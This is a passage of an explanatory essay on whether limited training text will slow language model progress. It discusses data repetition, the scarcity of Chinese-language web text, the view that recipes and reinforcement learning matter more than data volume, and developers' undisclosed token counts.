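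Villalobos and colleagues estimate that if the text stays fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models could still bring gains equivalent to about two more orders of magnitude of compute before progress levels off. The laws for the harm from repetition in dense models predict a smaller benefit from growing a model without adding text.

How much the levelling-off would matter depends on how much ability a small reduction in loss brings. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, further text would lower the loss of a model trained on 300 trillion fresh tokens by only about 0.01 nats, or about half a percent. Pachocki suggests, however, that a tiny improvement may bring a large gain in ability when the loss is near the lowest possible for a given text. Nobody knows what that lowest loss is, which he lists among the weaknesses of his measure. If he is right about the gain, the last hundredths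 of a nat matter most, and the text that supplies them is very valuable.

Text in particular languages and subjects also runs short long before text as a whole does. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports growing concern among Chinese experts about a lack of good Chinese-language text. Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, according to the tracker W3Techs, compared with nearly half for English, 6% for Spanish and 5% for Japanese. By Epoch AI's figures, 1.3% of the indexed web is 6.6 trillion tokens, of which perhaps 0.7 to 2.7 trillion are good enough to train on.

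W3Techs counts websites, not words, so this could be well off. Japanese has a larger share than Chinese despite having about a tenth as many speakers, which suggests that most Chinese writing happens outside the open web. Stan names WeChat and Douyin, whose owners don't share data with other developers, and writes that publishers have begun to forbid AI training on their work.

In June 2026 China's National Data Administration published a plan to build checked training datasets by 2028 in fields such as manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance and agriculture. The plan treats data as infrastructure that the state should provide. The choice of fields suggests that officials care more about specialised knowledge than about more general prose. Despite the shortage of general text, DeepSeek has trained on 33 trillion tokens, most of which were presumably in other languages, code or repeats.

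### The case that volume matters less

Sceptics of the data limit point out that disclosed budgets have stayed between 20 and 40 trillion tokens since the spring of 2025, while the losses of the best base models fell faster than at any time since 2022. Patel and Han found that better text helped more than better models, at a scale where the amount of text made no difference. Magic cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 50. On this view, the amount of text a run needs depends on the training recipe, and recipes have been improving much faster than the web has grown.

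Much of the progress also comes from sources other than pretraining text. Ivanov fitted the capability scores of his 19 open models to their base models' loss and their release dates. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the rate at which the best open models were improving overall. So around half of the gains in open models came from something that loss doesn't measure, and reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate. It trains on tasks with checkable answers and the model's own attempts at them, and a developer can produce any quantity of both. Ivanov says it is unknown whether the same proportion holds for closed models.

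This argument is strong for coding and mathematics, where software can check an answer, but weaker for everything else. Raschka describes pretraining as giving the model its knowledge and later training as teaching it to use that knowledge. Reinforcement learning can't supply a fact about Slovenian law, for example. Reinforcement learning may also depend on a strong base model, as Anthropic's best models by capability score are also those with the lowest loss.

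The two positions disagree more about how training recipes will improve than about the evidence. If efficiency keeps improving tenfold or more every year or two, the text already collected will support better models for a long time. If the gains of 2026 come from a backlog of fixes that each company can apply only once, budgets will start to grow again and the forecast dates for running out of text will matter. Magic's 500-fold gain in less than two years includes both continuing improvement and one-time fixes, since the company describes its early runs as unstable and full of bugs.

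### What the developers don't publish

Anyone trying to decide between these positions lacks the most important numbers. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish the loss of their base models but not the number of training tokens. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu publish the total number of tokens but not how many were unique. Magic published compute and loss but not token or parameter counts. The exceptions are the Allen Institute for AI and the Soofi team, whose reports let readers work out the number of passes over the data.

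Companies have a commercial reason for this secrecy. Pachocki wrote that publishing the losses gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, and repeat rates would show rivals how much good text a company owns and how much training it has learned to get from that text. A company could keep most of that private by releasing three figures for each run: the total tokens, the unique tokens after deduplication, and the share of text that a model wrote. With those figures and each model's loss, outsiders could see whether the companies' recent gains came with more unique text, more repetition or neither.
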